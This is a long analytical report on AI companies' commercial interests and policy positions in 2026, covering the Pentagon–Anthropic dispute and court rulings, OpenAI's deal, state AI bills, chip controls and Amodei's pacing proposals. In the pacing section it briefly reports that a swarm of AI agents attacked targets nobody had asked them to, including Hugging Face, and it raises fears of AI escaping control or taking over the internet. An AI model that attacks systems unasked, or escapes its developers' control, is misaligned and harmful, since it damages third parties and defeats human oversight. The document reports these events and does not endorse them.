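Officials usually answer the worry about dependence by pointing to competition. GSA says it welcomes more AI suppliers. MeriTalk reported that GSA officials were already trying in 2025 to lengthen the short-term deals to keep suppliers from gradually spreading through agencies' systems. The health department plans to follow its no-bid purchase of Claude with a competition that could give contracts to several companies. The Pentagon said in June that it would no longer rely on a single AI provider. In Britain, Anthropic's engineers are supposed to train civil servants to maintain the job-seekers' assistant on their own.

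Having several suppliers helps only if an agency can move its work between them. An agency that has four chatbots but has built its working tools around Claude still depends on Anthropic. Smaller suppliers may also disappear. Ask Sage, which sells AI services to agencies, protested against the $1 deals. It argued that very low first-year prices with no clear price afterwards could reduce competition later, according to Centre Law Group's *GSA’s $1 or Less AI Deals*.

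The export-control order of June 2026, which took Anthropic's newest models offline everywhere, exposed a further problem for governments outside the United States. A foreign ministry with contracts with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would still have depended on the US Commerce Department, because all three companies had to obey it. Running the models in a domestic data centre would not have solved this if an American company still controlled them. India has funded a local company, Sarvam, to train a national model. Such a model could keep public services running if Washington cut off access, but it would be weaker than the best American models.

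## The 2026 Pentagon dispute: what Anthropic and OpenAI each gave up

In February 2026 the Pentagon made Anthropic choose between its government business and two limits on how the military could use its models. Anthropic kept the limits, and OpenAI had its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the talks collapsing.

### The contract and its two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement to develop prototypes, with what Anthropic called a $200 million ceiling. OpenAI, Google and xAI received awards of the same size. The Pentagon could spend less, so the agreement was worth at most an average of $100 million a year to Anthropic.

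According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), military users had fewer restrictions than Anthropic's commercial customers. They could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks people without a human decision. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use. The Pentagon had accepted these limits for about two years and had given Anthropic a top-secret security clearance during that time.

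In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted to replace all of Anthropic's restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. For example, an agency might lawfully buy millions of people's location records, and AI could turn them into a profile of each person.

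Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court, accepted that a company may turn down the government's business. But he argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company can't embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had suggested that officials call it when they needed an exception to one of the limits. Officials might not have time to do that in an emergency.

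Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports identified the operation as the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use. A general might still reasonably worry about a supplier that asks such questions.

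### The refusal and the ban

On 9 January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. Or Hegseth might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

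Anthropic therefore knew much of what it could lose when Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. He had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. That would have covered Amazon and Google, which supply computing to Anthropic and also sell to the military. The formal letter that Anthropic received on 4 March was much narrower. Anthropic's chief executive told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that it applied only to their use of Claude in Pentagon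 contracts.

Negotiations continued after Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic still wanted the Pentagon as a customer, so its refusal was not a general objection to military work.

### Two lawsuits, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts. They reached opposite results.

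| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk the law covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so that it stops working |
| First decision | 26 March: blocked the government's actions | 8 April: left the designation in force |
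| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by 2–1 |
| Did the government punish Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it. In his four-page memo justifying the designation, Michael complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also thought the government had not acted as if it really feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security days before calling it a danger, and the Pentagon had kept negotiating after the designation. By the summer, the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could reach into a deployed model. Lin set aside the designation under section 3252 and, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of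 Anthropic* (2026), blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

The appeals court had signalled a different attitude in April, when it weighed the Pentagon's wartime needs against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Writing for the majority in September, Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic had no remote off switch. But the company shapes how each new version of Claude behaves, and the Pentagon cannot use old versions indefinitely. Katsas saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that they made no difference, because the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". In the majority's view, the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term.

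Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering deception and subversion, and thought a contractor that openly enforces agreed limits does neither. She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting Hegseth's demands and becoming a national security threat.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. Meanwhile, the designation under the 2018 law keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's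 supply chain.

Neither court had to decide why Anthropic refused. Katsas's remark about noble intentions did not stop the majority from ruling for the Pentagon, so it is hardly evidence for the policy view.

### What Anthropic told the courts it could lose

Three Anthropic executives gave written evidence in March. The Standard quotes all three, and The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court* reproduces much of the declaration by Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer.

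| Executive | What was at risk |
|---|---|
| Rao, finance | Hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue if customers thought the ban covered only Pentagon work |
| Rao, finance | 50–100% of revenue from defence contractors and others that depend on the Pentagon, if they thought it covered all business with Anthropic |
| Rao, finance | "Multiple billions of dollars" of 2026 revenue across the company, allowing for how customers might react |
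| Thiyagu Ramasamy, public sector | More than $150 million of annual recurring revenue from existing and expected defence contracts |
| Paul Smith, sales | About $180 million of negotiations with financial institutions disrupted, and a $15 million contract paused |
| Paul Smith, sales | An expected $100 million or more from a partner that dropped Claude for a Food and Drug Administration project |

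Ramasamy had expected more than $500 million a year from the public sector, so losing $150 million would have left roughly $350 million if the damage had stopped at defence contracts. But Ramasamy warned that all of the expected revenue could disappear if defence contractors cut their ties with Anthropic.

Private customers had also become nervous. Anthropic's lawyer told Lin that a pharmaceutical company wanted to shorten its contract by 10 months and that a financial services company had paused talks over a $50 million deal, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*. With the $5 million that one customer cut from its contract, the deals in Smith's declaration total about $300 million. Much of that money was delayed or had never been certain. The rest of the billions Rao cited was a forecast of how other customers would behave.

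To get an emergency order, Anthropic had to show the judge serious harm that a later payment could not repair, so Rao had good reason to stress the worst case. Anthropic also had reason to reassure its customers, and four days before Rao's estimate became public, Amodei told them that the "vast majority" were unaffected. Both statements could be true, because Rao's largest figure depended on customers treating the ban as broader than it legally was.

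The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Posts $19B in Revenue as Talks With the Pentagon Resume* put Anthropic's annualised revenue by then at about $19 billion, more than double the figure at the end of 2025. If "multiple billions" meant $2–4 billion, the company was warning of a loss equal to 11–21% of a year's revenue at that rate. Rao's declaration also put Anthropic's total revenue to date at just over $5 billion. The two figures are compatible, according to a Reuters report posted by the forum user latinodev, because the $5 billion covered sales from 2023 to December 2025, whereas annualised revenue projects a recent short period over a full year.

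Lin's order of 26 March blocked most of the government's actions within a month, so Rao's forecast was never properly tested. In September Anthropic still said that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic's revenue grew so fast in 2026 that it could hide $2 billion in lost sales.

Unnamed insiders told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that a lasting ban would cost Anthropic tens of billions of dollars in direct and indirect contracts over the coming years. This estimate is very rough, but it suggests that $200 million was a small part of what Anthropic put at risk.

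### What OpenAI's deal cost it among consumers

*Anthropic sues the Pentagon after being labeled a threat to national security* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI seemed to have agreed to supply its models without the contractual limits Anthropic wanted. OpenAI said that other contractual and technical safeguards would produce the same restrictions in practice, but many critics doubted this.

US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on 28 February from the day before, according to Sensor Tower, a market intelligence firm cited by Quartz. Downloads of Claude rose 51% over the same weekend, and the app reached first place in Apple's US App Store. Altman conceded that the announcement had looked opportunistic and sloppy, and OpenAI renegotiated some of the terms. The amended terms said that the Pentagon would not intentionally use OpenAI's models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

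An increase of 295% means almost four times as many uninstalls as the day before, which may still be a small share of users. Suppose 100,000 people normally delete the app each day. On the day of the jump 395,000 would do so, or 295,000 more than usual. If the excess then halved every day, it would add up to about 590,000 people. Suppose 5% of them had been paying $20 a month and all of those cancelled for a year:

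590,000 × 5% × $240 ≈ $7 million

OpenAI earns that in about an hour and a half at its third-quarter rate. The inputs are invented, but even a loss ten times as large would have been less than the $200 million ceiling of the Pentagon contract OpenAI already had. People who delete the phone app can also keep using ChatGPT on the web, and deleting the app does not by itself cancel a subscription.

Sensor Tower's figure covers only one day, so it doesn't show how long people stayed away. Any lasting effect on sales was probably small, given how fast OpenAI's revenue grew over the year. It is also hard to estimate revenue from a first place in the App Store, because rankings mostly reflect recent downloads and many people who download a free app never pay for it.

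### Why Anthropic might have refused

Anthropic's $40 million in political gifts was too small to reveal much about its motives, but its refusal put far more at risk. If Amodei saw a 50% chance that Hegseth would carry out the threat and expected that to cost the company $2 billion, the expected loss was $1 billion, or 25 times the gifts. Anthropic may have been more optimistic. Soon afterwards, two lawyers wrote in Lawfare that the designation was "political theater" that would not hold up, and Anthropic's own lawyers may have thought the same. But the company could hardly have been sure of winning, and it has since lost one of the two cases.

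The protection view does not explain the refusal well. Anthropic provoked a president and a defence secretary who had told it how they would respond. On 26 February Hegseth was offering to drop the threat if Anthropic signed, and a company that mainly wanted safety from the state would probably have done so. Such a company might still refuse one demand to discourage further ones, or because it suspected that giving in would not make it safe. The government's lawyers later lent some support to that suspicion by arguing that Anthropic could secretly alter its models whatever the contract said.

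Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over the military's decisions. A ban on certain uses does give a company a small say in what a government does, and Anthropic gave up a lot to keep it. But Anthropic could not detect or prevent violations. It also offered to help the military switch to another provider, which would have ended any say it had. A company that wanted power over the military would more likely have signed, stayed inside the classified systems and made itself hard to replace.

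The policy view explains Anthropic's refusal better, but still only partly. Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, so refusing would not by itself stop the military from using AI for surveillance or weapons. If Anthropic cared only about the outcome, it had to hope that a public refusal would influence Congress, the courts or other labs. That hope had some basis, since OpenAI added a limit on surveillance within days, although its own users' anger may have mattered more than Anthropic's example.

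Anthropic may also have refused because it did not want to take part. It told the court that dropping the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". The formula for the four views leaves out this motive, because the weight m covers only better policy. But someone can refuse to take part in something they expect to happen anyway, as a doctor might refuse to attend an execution.

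On the investment view, the limits protected Anthropic's product and reputation. If Claude helped to kill the wrong people, the scandal could cost Anthropic more than any defence contract was worth. Staff might also have resigned if the company had given in, and they are expensive to replace. These are reasonable commercial arguments for the limit on weapons, since Amodei objected to that use partly because the product didn't work well enough. They are weaker for the limit on surveillance, because the product might have worked very well for that.

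In his statement of refusal, Amodei also said Anthropic had already given up several hundred million dollars of revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That decision pleased Washington, so all four views can explain it. The Pentagon dispute is more informative because Anthropic risked both its revenue and its standing.

### Was the refusal good marketing?

Quartz argues that the dispute gave Anthropic "a clear moral identity", something few AI companies can buy. It also cites card data from about 28 million US consumers, which showed a sharp rise in new paid subscribers between the first reports of the standoff and Amodei's statement in late February. Anthropic could presumably see this rise in its own sales figures, so by the time it refused, its leaders had some reason to expect that consumers would approve.

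They had much less reason to expect a profit. At $20 a month, Anthropic would have needed 625,000 extra subscribers for a year to replace $150 million of defence revenue, and more than eight million to replace $2 billion. Serving them would also have used scarce computing capacity.

Observers at the time expected Anthropic to lose money. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported the day after the ban that the company looked set to lose billions of dollars in potential revenue. Dan Ives, a Wedbush analyst, told Fortune (2026) that it was "a nightmare situation for Anthropic" because businesses would put projects on hold. Ives was wrong about how the year would turn out, but his reaction is evidence of what an informed outsider could expect at the time.

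Anthropic's rapid growth that spring is weak evidence for the marketing explanation. Its annualised revenue was $14 billion on 12 February and reached $19 billion by the end of the month, so nearly all of this increase came before the ban could have had any effect. People familiar with the figures attributed much of the growth to Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and businesses buy such tools mainly because they work.

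Anthropic also regained some of its access to officials through its new model, Mythos. On 7 April it announced that it would offer Mythos for cyber defence, and ten days later Amodei had what Anthropic called "productive and constructive" talks at the White House. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began using Mythos around the same time. Anthropic's leaders may have suspected in February that the government would soon need the model. If so, they had less to fear from a dispute than outsiders thought, although the June export-control order showed that a powerful model can also cause problems for its developer.

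Marketing may have made the refusal easier, but it is unlikely to have been the main reason. The company would have had to risk losing its frightened business customers to win the approval of consumers, who brought in much less money than was at stake.

### Why OpenAI might have agreed

OpenAI gave up little near-term revenue and gained standing with the Pentagon just as its competitor Anthropic lost it. The investment view easily explains this. Anthropic had been the first frontier lab on the government's classified networks, and another company was going to take over its work.

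Protection explains OpenAI's deal equally well. OpenAI reached it within hours of Trump's order, when every lab could see what happened to a supplier that refused. If the appeals ruling stands, the incentive to agree will last, because a lab that rejects a term the Pentagon considers essential will risk the same designation. The deal is weak evidence for the power view, since OpenAI seems to have accepted fewer limits on the government than Anthropic wanted.

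OpenAI's deal was the better result for policy if its safeguards prevent mass surveillance and autonomous killing, because OpenAI would then have the protections Anthropic wanted and would also have kept its influence. Amodei, whose company had just lost the Pentagon as a customer to OpenAI, dismissed the safeguards as "safety theater" in a memo to staff. He later apologised for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views.

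The two court rulings imply different things about OpenAI's safeguards. If Katsas was right that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential term, OpenAI presumably accepted that term, and its safeguards probably don't block any use the Pentagon considers lawful. If Lin was right that the government was punishing public criticism, the Pentagon may have been willing to quietly grant OpenAI much of what it had refused Anthropic.

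## Whether the companies' policy positions follow their commercial interest

In the Pentagon dispute, two companies faced one demand. Legislation allows a wider comparison because all five frontier companies faced the same bills, and outsiders can roughly estimate how much each bill would have cost them.

### Six fights over AI rules

The table gives rough judgements of how each position affected the company's earnings, compared with taking the other side. A plus sign means the position probably helped earnings, a minus sign means it probably hurt them, and a zero means the effect was small or unclear. A dash means the company took no clear public position.

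| Fight | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Against (+) | Cautiously for, after amendments (–) | Against (+) | Against (+) | Musk for (–) | Passed, then vetoed |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Wanted other agreements to count as compliance (+) | For (–) | Against, through trade groups (+) | Against, through trade groups (+) | – | Became law |
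| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | For the final version (0) | For the final version (0) | Against, through trade groups (+) | Against, through trade groups (+) | – | Became law in a weaker form |
| Federal preemption (since 2025) | For in 2025, softer in 2026 (+) | Against, unless federal rules are strong (–) | For (+) | For (+) | – | No law from Congress; Trump ordered lawsuits against states |
| Chip exports to China | Stopped supporting controls (0) | For strict controls (+) | For looser controls (+) | For looser controls (0) | – | Trump allowed some sales; tighter bills pending |
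| EU AI Act's code of practice (2025) | Signed (0) | Signed (0) | Signed (0) | Refused (+) | Signed the safety chapter only (+) | In use; the EU moved to delay other parts of the Act |

SB 1047 would have made developers of the most expensive models write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue them over a catastrophe. Anthropic asked for weaker enforcement, got much of what it wanted, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

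SB 53 requires much less. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed similar agreements with the federal government or the EU. Anthropic endorsed the bill. In a post quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei later wrote that the company had argued for a stronger version.

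The RAISE Act was originally stricter than California's SB 53. According to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and penalties, which brought it closer to SB 53. Leading the Future, the super PAC that fought the bill's sponsor, then supported the final version. OpenAI and Anthropic did too, though the law added little to their obligations because they already had to comply with SB 53.

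Preemption would spare companies from following different rules in different states. In 2025 congressional Republicans tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years without setting any federal rules. Amodei publicly opposed the ban, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a three-year freeze instead, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, the draft would have required OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind to undergo audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

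The AI Act binds every developer that sells general-purpose models in Europe, and signing the code of practice is just one way to show compliance. Signing therefore changed a company's costs only slightly. The delay applies to the rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit decisions, so it helps companies that use AI in those fields more than it helps the labs. A trade group whose members include Google and Meta had asked for a pause.

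### How well each view predicts the positions

The investment view predicts that a company will take the side that helps its earnings. This prediction is right for 15 of the 26 positions in the table and wrong for four. For the other seven, the effect on earnings is too small or unclear to support a prediction.

The policy view does worse overall. If we take it to mean that a company will back the stricter option, it is right 11 times out of 26. It is right about Anthropic all six times, but about the other four companies only five times out of 20.

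The protection view gives a clear prediction only about preemption, which the Trump administration wanted. That prediction holds for OpenAI, Google and Meta but not for Anthropic. The power view gives no prediction about these bills, because a founder who wanted a say in government could ask for strict rules or for none.

These counts are weaker evidence than they appear. Google and Meta often acted through the same trade groups, so their positions are hardly independent. A company may also sincerely believe that light regulation is good policy. In that case, Google's policy beliefs could explain its support for preemption as well as its investments could, and counting positions can't distinguish between the two explanations.

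Three of the investment view's four failures are Anthropic's positions on SB 1047, SB 53 and preemption, but none of the three cost the company much money. SB 53 mostly turned Anthropic's existing practices into law, and defenders of the investment view expect a large company to support such rules. Opposing preemption annoyed the White House but hardly raised Anthropic's compliance costs, because the California and New York laws ended up so similar. SB 1047 is somewhat better evidence against the view, since it would have exposed Anthropic to lawsuits, though the company hedged its support. The fourth failure is Musk's support for SB 1047, but a law that slowed the leaders might have helped xAI, which was then well behind its competitors.

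### The ban on Chinese-owned customers

Anthropic had never offered Claude in China, but Chinese companies could buy it through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025 Anthropic banned sales to any company that was more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or other countries Anthropic does not serve. OpenAI and Google also kept their products out of China but did not announce a similar ownership rule.

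Amodei later said the ban on Chinese-owned customers cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars in revenue. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $5 billion a year when it announced the ban, so a loss of $300 million would have been 6% of the total. That is a much larger sacrifice than its political donations. If Chinese-owned customers had continued to provide 6% of revenue as the company grew, they would have brought in about $4 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026.

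The figure comes from Anthropic, which has not explained the calculation or said what period it covers. Some customers may have got around the ban by changing their ownership or buying through a reseller.

Anthropic gave two reasons for the ban. Chinese law can force companies to share data with the state, which might use Claude for military or intelligence purposes. Chinese companies could also use Claude to improve their own models through distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a better model's answers. The second reason is partly commercial. If distillation helped Chinese competitors take 1% of Anthropic's sales, Anthropic would lose $680 million a year at its third-quarter sales rate, more than twice the cost of the ban if that was $300 million. The investment view and the policy view therefore both predict the ban, even though it reduced near-term revenue.

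### Chip controls and cheap Chinese models

The same problem arises with export controls on chips. Amodei wants the United States to keep advanced chips out of China so that an authoritarian state does not build the most powerful AI first. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei supports three bills to tighten the controls, MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security. But keeping chips out of China also weakens Anthropic's competitors there and may leave more chips for American buyers.

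Chinese competition became a more pressing commercial problem in 2026. In October Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, according to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026). In August Joe Grogan, a former domestic policy adviser to Trump, wrote in the Washington Examiner's *Big AI subsidizes the Left* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic executives had spent weeks warning about cheaper Chinese models. He accepts that the challenge from China is real, but argues that the companies want Republicans to treat "their business worries as a national emergency".

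Curbs on Chinese models could be worth a great deal to American labs. If cheap alternatives forced Anthropic to cut its prices by 5% and it sold no more as a result, it would lose $3.4 billion a year at its third-quarter revenue rate. Labs can recognize this benefit without any secret plan, and their executives can worry about both Chinese prices and the Chinese military.

OpenAI has much the same interest as Anthropic in weak Chinese competitors, but Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has stopped supporting export controls while Anthropic has continued. If that interest explained Anthropic's advocacy, OpenAI should have kept lobbying for the controls too.

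OpenAI may have other commercial reasons, since it needs export licences for its data centres in the Gulf and good relations with Nvidia, which wants to sell to China. But Anthropic also buys Nvidia's chips, and in December 2025 the White House sided with Nvidia by allowing sales of some advanced chips to China. Anthropic has kept a position that irritates both a supplier and the president. This is modest evidence that it cares about the policy itself, although it might expect to gain more than OpenAI from weaker Chinese labs.

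### The call to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) argued that AI companies should improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which could outrun people's ability to control it. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

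His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

A lab that calls for a general slowdown may benefit commercially if it is already ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning. It had just had two profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares. A general slowdown then could have preserved its lead. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

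That phrase makes the proposal weak evidence of sacrifice, but not evidence of greed, because a lab that cared about safety would also prefer a slowdown that its competitors had to join.

The reaction of Anthropic's competitors complicates the commercial explanation. Karpf notes that Altman and Musk both responded favourably to the idea of a slowdown, although neither had the leading lab. If a slowdown mainly protected the leader, they should have opposed it. They may have shared Amodei's fears, or seen that every lab could save money if the race became less intense. They could also voice support without giving anything up.

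In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for a law. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to outside tests and accept embedded evaluators. They would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to improve later ones. The government could block the training or release of a dangerous model, through a process designed to prevent arbitrary decisions.

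Two other passages fit the investment view badly. Amodei wrote that complying with the new law should not protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. Industries that accept regulation often ask for that protection in return. He also wanted states to be free to go further than federal law in most areas, which would leave Anthropic with more rules to follow.

### The six-week delay

In the November essay, Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. No security incident prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks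 "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into better models. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled both measures. Lifland (2026) reports the median estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

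| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Pretraining delay of six weeks | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| 14-day wait, used throughout | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all office work about 4 weeks later |
| 60–90 day wait, as proposed for the law | The same two milestones arrive about 2 months and 3.5–5 months later |

A six-week delay gains only two or three days because the rest of the company's research continues. Staff can still run smaller experiments, improve existing models and prepare a better training run for January. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, and considers the 14-day wait more valuable.

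Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress, so their result does not independently confirm Lifland's. In their analysis, waiting has a limited effect because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. Amodei, in his September essay, had hoped for an extra year or two, which is much longer than either the 37-day or the 126-day delay.

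The estimate of two to three days measures how much the delay slowed AI, not what it cost Anthropic. It also leaves out Anthropic's stated purpose, better security, which could be worth having even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same date. But it does mean the delay contributed very little to the slowdown Amodei had called for.

The cost to Anthropic depends on how much the new model would have added to sales. The company earned about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter. If the model would have raised that by 10%, and its release slips by the full six weeks, then Anthropic loses

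10% × $1.3 billion × 6 ≈ $800 million

The 10% figure is invented. The true loss could be much smaller, because Anthropic can use some of the idle computing capacity to serve customers and may make up part of the delay later by training faster. The loss could also be larger if a competitor releases a better model in the meantime and customers switch to it and stay.

Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Reuters figures in Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026). Some of the rise may have been a recovery, since the shares had fallen below the offer price of $83 the week before. Still, shareholders who expected serious damage from the delay would probably have sold.

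Anthropic may have given up more earlier in the year. Amodei says it had its Mythos-class models in February but shared them only with selected cyber-defence partners until June, when it had better safeguards against cyberattacks and released them generally. Constantin reports that he thinks the delay probably sacrificed "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But commercial interest could also explain the decision, because a damaging attack carried out with Mythos would have been terrible for business, and the limited release made Anthropic useful to the government while the two were in court.

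### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks has accused Anthropic of using fear to get rules that suit it. In October 2025, as Trump's chief AI adviser, he wrote that the company was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and blamed Anthropic for the wave of state laws, which he said was hurting start-ups. Axios reported in December 2026 that he had also called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture.

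James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, told the New York Post that a company benefits from regulation "because it hinders your competitors" (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, Carney (2026) argues that "capture" is the wrong word because the large companies are writing the proposed rules from the start, so they don't need to win over a regulator.

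The charge that the companies' policy positions follow their commercial interest is plausible, because large labs can most easily afford to comply with new rules and will probably advise the officials who write them. A rule requiring testing before release could also be harder on open models, because a developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded. Most of the best open models are Chinese, and they compete with Anthropic on price.

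Amodei replied in 2025 that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic would hurt itself by damaging start-ups because tens of thousands of them use Claude. This answers the charge about small start-ups well, but it doesn't address companies just above the threshold. Compliance costs of $20 million would be 3.3% of revenue for a lab with $600 million in sales, compared with about 0.03% for Anthropic. If Anthropic wanted to use regulation against competitors, these mid-sized labs would be the most likely victims, along with Chinese developers. But Anthropic probably worries more about OpenAI and Google, which could easily afford the same costs.

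Sacks also challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to show they were sincere. In September 2026 he told them to slow down if they wanted to and to stop asking for anything in return, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. By November Anthropic had partly met this challenge by delaying its own model. Sacks preferred to discipline AI companies through lawsuits over defective products rather than an approval system. Amodei wanted regulation as well as lawsuits, so on paper his plan would burden Anthropic more than Sacks's would.

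Amodei's broader defence is Anthropic's record. In October he listed nine decisions from the past year that he said had helped safety and cost the company commercially, including support for SB 53, strict filters on biology questions, the delay of Mythos and the clash with the Pentagon. He was replying to Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an AI safety advocacy group, who had made his own list of nine. Calvin's list included deals for $500 billion of computing, heavy spending on automating AI research, and a revised safety policy that dropped a promise to slow down alone if Anthropic could not show that the risks were under control.

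Amodei called the computing deals and the research spending ordinary business that predated his call for pacing. He defended the revised policy as necessary for flexibility. He accepted that Anthropic could have done better on three other points, including a draft bill it had given to Congress.

### The leaked bill

The draft is the best evidence that Anthropic's commercial interests shape its policy work. The company had been showing it to legislators in private, and Politico published it on 16 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes its main terms:

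- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.
- The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
- Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The labs could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.
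- Federal law would override some state AI laws.

In *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, Rijo (2026) reports that the draft would let a court halt a model for 45 days and that it used both a computing threshold and a $500 million revenue test.

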